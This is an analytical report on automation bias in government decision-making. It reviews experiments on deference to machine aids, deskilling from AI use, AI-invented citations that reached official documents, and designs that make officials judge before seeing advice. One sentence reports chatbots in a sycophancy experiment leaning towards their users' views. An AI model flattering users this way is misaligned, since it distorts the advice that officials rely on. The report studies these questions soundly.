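A brief that leaves out the leaking mains does harm only if no reader asks about them. The best-known experiments on how readily people overrule a machine date from the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the monitoring in aircraft cockpits. Participants deferred to the machine a great deal. Officials in later experiments deferred less, but most of those experiments tested a different question, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

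### The flight-simulator experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's final report on several years of research for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced when something needed a response and recommended what to do. Skitka's team told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not.

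Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action on another six. Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%) although their instruments showed otherwise. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

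Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.7 for those who didn't. Judging by the published averages, it led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the students had kept relying on it as much, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. The brief in the desalination case was wrong on two points out of ten, which would put it at that limit, but the comparison is rough because a point in a file is not much like a gauge.

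The researchers also tested airline pilots, which is useful because students with a joystick have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This is a reason not to assume that officials who can recite the guidance on checking AI output will follow it.

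An official's memory of a decision may mislead anyone who investigates it later. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A minister who sincerely recalls that the engineers' figures supported the brief could be making the same mistake. The researchers also held some pilots accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the results. It may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

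Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that working in pairs didn't help either. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directions. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. That makes sense, because people who are warned to check the machine's advice can check what is in front of them. A minister and a private secretary reading the same two pages wouldn't know from that warning to look for an annex on leaks.

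### Attention and learned trust

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that when people follow an aid they know to be fallible, despite having better evidence in view, the reason has more to do with attention than belief. A person with several things to do can't watch all of them closely. Checking an aid that is nearly always right rarely turns up an error, so the person gradually shifts attention to tasks where it makes more difference. Usually nothing bad happens, and the habit gets stronger. By the time the aid fails, the person may not look at the contradicting evidence, or may look at it without taking it in.

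Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in both experts and beginners. They thought instructions and practice would not remove it, though the training in the crew experiment did reduce one kind of error. They also expected heavy workloads to make it worse, which is a concern for a private office with forty submissions to get through.

Some of this deference is reasonable. If checking a brief takes an hour and one brief in fifty contains a serious error, a minister would spend fifty hours, on average, to find each error, and might have prevented worse mistakes by spending that time elsewhere. But the minister can't tell which briefs contain serious errors without checking them.

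The explanation also implies that better aids get less scrutiny. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) that in earlier research, people consistently made more errors of this kind with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A better model can still let fewer errors through. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 100 points in 1,000 wrong and its readers catch half of them, so 50 get through. If a newer model gets only 20 wrong and its less watchful readers catch two, 18 get through, even though each error is much more likely to be missed. But a large enough drop in scrutiny could make the newer model more dangerous if its rare errors are also the most harmful.

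The behavior of Skitka's students fits the attention part of the explanation better than the trust part. On average, they thought the aid gave correct directions about 82% of the time, but it actually did so 94% of the time. They trusted it less than it deserved and still followed most of its mistakes. Skitka mentioned other possible causes to Aviation Today, including that people put in less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and that they treat computers as authorities.

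Alberdi (2009) objects to calling this "over-reliance". The term suggests that the user trusted the machine too much and that training is the obvious cure, but people miss things a machine hasn't flagged for several reasons, and training doesn't address all of them. The objection fits the desalination case. A minister who never asks about leaks may not have much faith in the brief. They were reading about a plant and a reservoir, and nothing made them think of pipes. Making that minister more suspicious of AI would probably lead them to ask harder questions about the plant, not about leaks.

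### Whether knowledge of the subject protects people

Rotating officials are worse placed than pilots in one respect, because they don't know the subject. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the research on automation bias in 2012, mostly from medicine and aviation. They called the effect fairly robust across fields and thought that inexperience with a task might make it worse.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists with different levels of experience to classify 50 mammograms, and showed them a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. A minister eleven weeks into the job knows much less about desalination than even the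 least experienced of these radiologists knew about mammograms.

However, experience with a machine can have the opposite effect from experience with a subject. Mosier found that more experienced pilots, who had seen the automation work properly thousands of times, were more prone to errors of omission. Rotating officials may be more likely to defer on both counts, because someone who takes the same AI assistant through three departments gets used to the assistant but stays new to the work.

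### The Dutch experiments

The public management researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran the most extensive set of experiments on how people in the public sector treat algorithmic advice. In the first, 605 people in the Netherlands received a prediction of teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

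A second experiment, with 904 people, replicated this result and also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that many people in the country stereotype negatively. The effect was equally strong whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

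The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants. They too deferred to the algorithm no more than to the expert, but this time they showed no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the likely reason is the childcare benefits scandal, which had dominated Dutch politics shortly before.

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often because of a small paperwork mistake, and ordered them to repay everything they had received. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. An algorithm that scored claims for risk helped select which ones officials would examine, and it gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. Officials examining high-scoring claims got no explanation of the scores. The algorithm was only partly responsible for the disaster, because officials and judges had applied the rule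 that a family should lose the entire benefit over a small mistake. But it selected a disproportionate number of families with a migrant background, and the high scores matched the suspicions some officials already had about those families. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Civil servants who had just lived through this would have good reason to hesitate before marking down a teacher from a minority. If that explains the result, experience can reduce selective adherence, which is encouraging. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the civil servants also differed from the participants in the second study in their work and training, and after months of news about discriminatory algorithms, many of them could probably guess what the researchers were looking for.

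In the Dutch study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human expert, whereas in the American study, Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who didn't. An official who accepts almost anything from either source would show no difference in the Dutch design and a large one in the American design. The Dutch result therefore supports only the narrower claim that officials don't give advice extra credit because it comes from a machine. That still matters here, because an AI brief usually replaces a human summary, and officials might have accepted the same £1.10 figure just as readily from a tired civil servant.

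### Cadets and aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment in which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI system or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

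People who knew the least about AI tended slightly towards algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the advice is good. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on the AI, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Many ministers who have used a chatbot for a few months would presumably fall into the middle group.

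Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were also 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could see all the identifying features and so could check the advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, members of the public switched to its answer an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. Cadets changed their minds almost twice as often when the adviser was said to be well tested, but whether it was an AI or a person made little difference.

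Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public got 52%, where guessing would get about 50%. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to prefer their own guess to an adviser's, so what looks like automation bias may be a reasonable response to not knowing the answer. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap between the groups, but five rounds are a fairly crude measure of skill. The public sample also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in 2025.

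Kahn and colleagues' estimate of algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, looks too high. They put it at about 45% for each group, which makes both groups appear much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The public group played 3,510 of the easier rounds, and AI advice accompanied about 45% of all rounds, so roughly 1,580 of the group's easier rounds would have included advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A person who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. This estimate is therefore not good evidence of how common aversion is, though aversion certainly exists. In the car-price experiment with GPT-5.1, people overturned nearly a third of correct answers.

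The cadets resisted bad advice, which still fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment.

### What officials report about themselves

In Snow's interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, front-line officials who worked with algorithmic decision tools every day said they seldom deferred to them. Most often they combined the tool's output with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". The next most common response was to ignore the tool. How officials used a tool seemed to depend on whether they understood it and saw value in it, whether it did what they expected, what they thought of human judgement, and whether they could modify the tool.

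These officials had an advantage over ministers, because they knew their own caseload and could recognise an odd result. Interviews are also a weak way to measure deference, because few professionals would say they approve advice without checking it. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine gave sensible answers about when an engine should be shut down. Snow's interviews are better evidence of why officials reject a tool, which they notice themselves doing, than of how often they accept its mistakes.

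Policymakers express similar caution when asked what kind of evidence they would like. Burlacu, in *GenAI*, reports an experiment in which 813 Italian policymakers chose between ways of producing a summary of scientific research. Bazzoli (2025), in *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, set out the design in advance. Each participant imagined having a budget for evidence and three months to develop a policy proposal, then chose between two summaries eight times. A summary by experts took two weeks to two months and cost €1,000 to €4,000. A summary by AI alone could arrive in a day for €250. An AI summary reviewed by experts fell between the two in price and speed.

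The policymakers strongly disliked the AI-only summaries, even allowing for the savings in time and money. They preferred AI with expert review both to AI alone and to experts alone. Half of them read that the model had been validated by comparing its output with that of human experts, and they were more willing to accept AI with or without expert review. The cadets also gave more weight to an adviser that had supposedly been tested. Trusting a system more because it is labeled as tested is sensible as long as the label is true, and it gives suppliers a strong reason to obtain that label.

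All these choices were hypothetical. The participants had no real deadline and never saw a summary, and the scenario gave them three months, which is longer than ministers usually get. The organisers had hoped for at least 1,000 responses from a list of 13,000 people, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in evidence. Participants could also choose expert review without having to find the time or money for it. In the Home Office, where the need for review was just as clear, experts checked 0.3% of the asylum summaries.

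Research on consumers doesn't settle whether ministers would prefer human or machine advice. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, an American Marketing Association summary of a meta-analysis, reports that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but have no such preference when they judge it as bystanders. The preference is also weaker when the decision has little personal relevance. A minister has to act on the advice, but somebody else will pay the water bills, so the decision may feel less personal than choosing one's own doctor.

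### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the experiments left in view. In the Dutch studies, the evidence against the prediction was on the same page as the prediction, and participants had nothing else to do. Skitka's students also had contradicting evidence in front of them, but they were steering at the same time, and they followed most of the bad advice. A minister is as busy as the students were but doesn't have the contradicting evidence in view. The annex on leaking mains isn't in the brief, so none of these experiments shows how a minister would respond to its absence. The closest evidence is the students' 41% rate of omission errors, but they could have caught every one of those events by looking at another part of the screen.

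Length of use also matters, and survey participants meet the algorithm only once, which gives them no time to become comfortable with it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves warn that it is too early to rule out automation bias in government, because officials may become more trusting as they get used to AI. The psychologists who named algorithm aversion found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it more quickly than they do in a person who makes the same one. That could protect officials from a bad tool or put them off a good one, but only if they see the mistakes. An official who tries to look up an invented reference will trust the model less afterwards, while one who doesn't notice a missing annex will think the brief was fine. Daily use could therefore make officials too suspicious of the errors they can catch and too relaxed about the others.

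The form of the advice also varied. Most of these experiments used a score, a label or a short recommendation, and a person can simply reject a score. An LLM also gives reasons in fluent prose, and readers may come to regard those reasons as their own.

The closest thing to a test of such prose comes from medicine. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose and let them consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors given only sound recommendations averaged 84.9%. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower on average.

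No group in this trial worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors missing out on good advice rather than being harmed by bad advice. The sample was also small. Still, the doctors were trained in both the subject and the tool's weaknesses, and had the patient's details in front of them, yet they clearly did worse with fluent wrong advice than with right advice. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent trial with ministers or the officials who write for them. Until somebody does, this trial is better evidence about AI briefings than the Dutch studies of civil servants, because the doctors read the kind of text that an LLM produces. The Dutch studies are still better evidence on whether officials favour a machine over a person.

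Selective adherence might also take a different form with LLMs. The algorithm in the Dutch experiments gave everyone the same prediction, and participants chose whether to believe it. With a chatbot that leans towards its user's view, as the ones in the sycophancy experiment did, some of that selection would happen before the official reads the advice.

### When the minister has also asked a chatbot

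Machine advice can change a decision even when the person receiving it doesn't defer completely. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 online participants played a city manager who makes a forecast, receives numerical advice and then revises the forecast. When advice came from both an employer's AI system and a personal one, participants gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate and about two-thirds to the AI advice.

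This creates a problem for the human adviser. Liu and Sinchaisri analyse it with a model of an adviser who knows roughly what a chatbot will recommend but not whether the decision-maker will ask it. Suppose the minister's first guess at the cost of the plant's water is £1.80, a chatbot gives £1.10 and the engineers know the answer is £2.40. If the engineers report their figure honestly and the minister weights all three equally, the estimate rises to only £1.77. Without the chatbot, averaging the guess and the engineers' figure would have given £2.10.

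An engineer who cared only about the minister settling on £2.40 would have to say £3.00 if the minister had not asked a chatbot and £4.30 if the minister had, so no single figure works in both cases. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the adviser's unavoidable error is zero when the decision-maker will definitely use the chatbot or definitely won't, is largest somewhere in between, and grows with the decision-maker's relative trust in the chatbot.

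Civil servants should not respond by exaggerating, and the model assumes that the decision-maker never notices the exaggeration, but a minister soon would. An official can explain why £1.10 is wrong only if they know the minister has read it somewhere. Ministers' private use of chatbots therefore also weakens the advice they get from people, even if they give the chatbot only a third of the weight.

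### Errors that reached official advice

Some public bodies have passed on AI errors without checking them. In October 2025 a safety group led by Birmingham City Council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence referred to trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place. The chief constable at first told MPs that the mistake came from a web search, but in January 2026 he corrected this and said it came from Microsoft Copilot. The home secretary said she no longer had confidence in him, and he retired soon afterwards.

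A single search of West Ham's fixtures would have exposed the error, but the invented match fitted the force's case and nobody had a motive to check it. The police inspectorate concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already wanted, so this resembles selective adherence more than blind faith in a machine. The invented match was also only one of several faults in the intelligence, and the group might well have barred the supporters without it.

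In Australia, the employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, published in 2025, cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment on Robodebt. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and repaid part of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed, which, if true, means that the references had given them little support.

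In the third case, Alaska's education commissioner used generative AI in 2024 to draft a policy on mobile phones in schools, and the draft cited studies that did not exist. She said she had corrected the references before the state board met, but the document the board voted on still contained some of the false material.

These incidents show that invented material can get past professionals whose job includes checking it. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports from the same period had no errors, or had errors that no one found. The cases that become public are also unrepresentative, because an outsider with a search engine can check in a minute whether a football match or a journal article exists, but omissions are seldom found that way.

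## Whether officials learn from AI briefings or lose skill

Noticing a missing annex requires knowledge of the subject. How many people in a department have that knowledge in five years will depend partly on what its officials learn while working with AI. A briefing can affect the quality of today's decision, what the official knows afterwards, and how much knowledge remains in the department after that official leaves. Improving one of these doesn't guarantee improving the others.

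If the desalination brief had been perfect, the minister would have made a sound decision on Friday but might have been unable to explain it a month later. The official who asked the tool for two pages would still not have read the annex on leaking mains, so could not have told a successor about it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, recommends that organisations manage productivity and professional competence as separate outcomes, because AI can raise productivity while weakening competence.

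### The expertise paradox

The Institute for Government describes a paradox. LLMs make subject knowledge more valuable, because officials need it to check what the models write. But junior officials have usually acquired that knowledge by gathering evidence, synthesising it and turning it into proposals, which LLMs do quickly. Saving time on these tasks doesn't solve the problem. An official could use a free afternoon to visit a water company, but one who has never studied the file won't know what to ask or what to make of the answers.

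One of the two remedies the Institute suggests is for a department to reserve some basic tasks for junior officials to do themselves. This fits the way departments already work, so it could start soon, but the department would lose some of the time the software was meant to save. The rule would also be hard to enforce on juniors who have ChatGPT on their own phones.

Alternatively, the department could change how officials learn. Senior officials could take responsibility for teaching juniors, as partners in leading law firms do, or juniors could work on the front line before moving into policy. Teaching takes up senior officials' time, and starting on the front line means recruits take longer to become useful in policy. The Institute would start by reserving tasks, pilot the more ambitious ideas, and recruit more people who have worked in the sector they will cover. Apprenticeship can't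 wait too long, though, because it needs senior officials who learned the subject without AI.

All this assumes that people learn less when AI does the reading. Researchers have tested that assumption, mostly on students.

### Tests without the AI

Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared secondary-school pupils in Turkey who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, or without AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. Bastani and colleagues write that these pupils used it as a "crutch". Pupils with the hints solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and did about as well on the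 test. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both AI groups were far ahead.

A newer experiment is closer to a briefing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. One of the three topics was carbon capture, which a new energy minister might well need to understand. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, then tested everyone without it. The group without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points. In a second test a week later, the group without AI scored 50.0%, and the AI group's advantage was 3.9 points.

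Both results are somewhat uncertain. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. Excluding students who later admitted this reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations, while excluding only those whom supervisors caught reduces it to 0.24. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, but the smaller gain there could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

How students used the AI seems to have mattered. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, while 9% had it do the work for them. The second group's essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but when these students wrote unaided a week later, they had no advantage. This is weak evidence on its own, because the second group had only about half a dozen students and they chose to use the AI this way. However, Contractor and Reyes also found six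 experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, people steered towards using it to support their own work did better on later tests.

Other tutoring experiments give mixed but often positive results. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, learners given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports that an AI tutor for mathematical proofs improved the homework of 148 students but had no significant effect on their exams. Contractor and Reyes put the average effect across 14 other studies at 0.19 standard deviations in favour of AI. AI therefore does not generally make people learn less, at least with tools like these over the periods tested.

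But Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, and a busy official may use AI to spend less time studying. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from an online learning platform. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on written problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9%. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students also built less lasting knowledge. An official who studies with an LLM for ten minutes instead of an hour could end up knowing less, even if the LLM makes each minute more productive.

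These results suggest that reading an AI summary and discussing the file with an AI will have different effects. With a summary, the AI has already synthesized the material for the official, much as ordinary GPT-4 solved the problems for the Turkish pupils. An official who reads the file and asks the AI to explain the difficult parts works more like the undergraduates who kept some of their gains.

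A minister who reads a civil servant's brief doesn't do the synthesis, so the minister probably learns little less if AI writes the brief instead. The official who would have written it loses practice. In *Generative AI rollout in government*, Sturdy and Dobson, former senior civil servants who now train officials, advise officials to draft a ministerial briefing without AI first, because someone who can explain a problem clearly is better prepared when the minister challenges them. This is their professional judgement rather than a finding, but it fits the experiments.

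### Feeling informed

Officials who know they have learned little can ask a specialist or go back to the file. The danger is greater if a fluent answer leaves them feeling well informed. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested this in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* with 85 students and recent graduates. Some used an ordinary chatbot, while others used versions that made them do more of the thinking, for example by giving hints.

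Participants who used the ordinary chatbot to learn about an academic concept rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 on average, but a researcher gave their written explanations of it an average of 1.90 out of 3. They scored 1.40 out of 4 on a logic puzzle, on which participants who received hints did significantly better. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, reports that Bastani's pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned.

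However, every group in Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment had a chatbot, so the results can't show whether AI made people more confident than a textbook would have. (The paper at one point describes using the ordinary chatbot as learning "without AI support".) The differences in the groups' marks on the concept task, which is more like a briefing than the puzzle is, could be due to chance. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI raised test scores but didn't change students' ratings of their own knowledge, so it is unclear how often AI help inflates confidence. But in both experiments, people's sense of what they knew was a poor guide to their marks, so a department shouldn't judge a briefing tool by asking ministers whether they feel better informed.

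People who know a subject may still not understand what AI has done for them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) compares experts and novices in a group of 18 and concludes that expertise is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding the result. One expert handed the whole job to AI agents and chose not to look at the intermediate steps. A department that keeps its water engineers therefore still has to make sure they read the file.

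### Doctors who used AI routinely

The student experiments mostly concern skills people are still learning. Much less is known about whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025.

Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would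 have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

Because this was not a randomised trial, differences between the patients, seasonal changes or some other trend could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised for years, so the doctors may still have been able to spot adenomas but have got out of the habit of searching as hard. If so, they might recover quickly, but the patients they examined in the meantime would be no better off than if the doctors had lost the skill.

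Beginners may respond differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with such software later scored better on colonoscopy quality measures than doctors who trained conventionally. The study used existing records and covered only six endoscopists, so it is even weaker evidence than the Polish result. Both findings could be right, because marks on the screen may teach beginners what to look for while leading experts to look less carefully.

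### What carries over to officials

Neither group closely resembles officials. The Turkish pupils were practising how to solve problems, whereas a minister mainly needs to understand a subject well enough to question the people who work on it. The American undergraduates are more like a new minister, because they studied something unfamiliar under time pressure. But their tests covered facts and concepts, not whether they could notice that a cost figure depended on an unrealistic assumption or say what an article had left out.

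Endoscopists make the same kind of visual judgement many times a week, and an official's knowledge of how water companies behave may fade more slowly or differently. The Polish study is useful mainly as a warning that experience may not protect people from losing skill.

Research on other professionals may be more relevant. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This fits the Institute for Government's paradox, because a senior lawyer can compare the draft with what they already know, while a junior may have nothing to compare it with. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test without AI. If drafting a submission is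 at all like drafting a patent, departments should worry more about their recruits than their senior staff.

### Eighteen months in post

A minister may have little reason to learn about desalination, since they may be gone within two years and their next job may be in defence. When a minister will decide on a subject only once, an accurate brief may be enough, even if it teaches them nothing.

But a minister who spends eighteen months in the same department will face several decisions about water. If the minister learned from the plant that a low unit cost may be based on running at full capacity, they can ask the same question about the reservoir, and later about a power station in another department. Ministers probably learn to ask such questions by asking them and hearing the answers, so a tool that lets them ask questions about the file could give them more practice, if they use it to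 do so.

The permanent staff matter more, because everyone else relies on them to check the brief. As an invented example, suppose a water team has eight officials who know the subject well enough to notice that the annex on leaks is missing. Two leave each year, and two juniors reach the same standard by reading files and drafting submissions. If AI takes over the reading and drafting, and juniors no longer reach that standard, the team will have six of these officials after one year and none after four.

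The team would produce briefs faster from the first week, so a three-month trial would measure the time saved but not the loss of expertise. Reported errors might even fall, because fewer people could recognise them. Real teams wouldn't decline this neatly, since juniors also learn from meetings, mistakes and colleagues. But the example shows why a department can't wait until it notices bad briefs to check whether it is losing expertise.

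### What stays in the department

For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian federal, state and territory bodies between November 2024 and January 2025. Officials were already worried about losing skill, and many expected their agencies to rely less on people, and more on AI, for institutional memory and analysis.

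Experienced staff were increasingly using AI to take minutes and write first drafts of briefs, tasks that junior officials had often done. A junior who takes the minutes of a difficult meeting hears which arguments senior officials take seriously and which they drop. A junior who reads an automatic transcript afterwards may not learn the same thing, and a busy one may never read it.

One interviewee warned of "learned helplessness" among staff without the analytical skills to use AI tools well. Another feared that officials would set aside their own expertise because "maybe it knows something that I don't". Interviewees also wanted staff to remain able to do the work by hand if the system went down. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, give policymakers similar advice and warn that whole institutions can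 lose skills as well as individuals. An agency that occasionally prepared a brief without AI would find out whether its staff could still do the work by hand and how much they still knew.

Most of the Australians did not oppose AI, and the vast majority thought it would add to what public servants could do rather than replace them. Many hoped it would free staff from routine work, though one thought the remaining jobs might be more psychologically demanding. Hart and colleagues found participants partly through professional networks, and the interviews averaged 33 minutes. The interviews are good evidence of what senior officials expected, but they didn't measure whether anyone had lost a skill.

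AI could also help a department keep and search its records. Automatic minutes might preserve discussions that would otherwise go unrecorded. Some of the Australians described using AI to find out what earlier ministers and parties had said about an issue, which would help any newcomer. But records based on an incomplete brief will have the same gaps. If the department files the two-page desalination brief and the minutes of a meeting that relied on it, an official who looks up the reasons for the decision three years later will read about a plant and a reservoir, but not about leaks. The annex on leaks will still be in the archive, but there may be nobody left who knows to look for it.

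## Designing the brief so that the official judges first

A department can change when an official sees the machine's view and what appears beside it, though this won't restore lost expertise. People who believe that good design keeps the official in charge argue that how much officials defer to a machine depends on how they receive its advice. On this view, the minister in the desalination case went wrong partly because she began with a finished two-page brief that gave her no reason to stop and think.

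Attempts to reduce deference to AI through design have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis found seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which the intervention made it worse, and six with no clear effect.

### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes users think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 Americans recruited online. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient three times out of four, suggested a swap and explained it. In one version, participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the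 third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they had a forcing design. The three forcing designs did about equally well. In these cases, people named the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 27% with a forcing design, and 8% when they saw the suggestion immediately. Forcing therefore prevented a little under half of the loss in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

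Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy (57% against 56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the published averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. This rough calculation suggests that forcing made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Forcing is worth using only when following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

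Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to perform best on bad advice when using the designs they liked and trusted least. A department that chose its briefing tool by a satisfaction survey might therefore reject the one that best protected it from bad advice. When the advice was bad, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who don't, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance, but both groups improved by similar amounts at the simpler task of spotting the ingredient.

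Meal photographs are very different from government decisions, so the result may not apply there. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, and planted errors in three of them. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to say how the result would differ if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions, but no group clearly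 beat the control group after adjustment for the number of comparisons. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful than looking for assumptions.

In a second analysis in the same paper, people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than the control group, but the analysis probably has its outcome reversed. It ranks the four groups in the opposite order to the raw results, and it shows people as more accurate on drafts with errors, when the raw results show them as less accurate. If the outcome is reversed, looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of misjudging a draft. This matters for briefings because a hidden assumption made the £1.10 figure wrong. However, GPT-4o also wrote the questions about assumptions, and a model that never received the passage on full capacity would have trouble writing a question about it.

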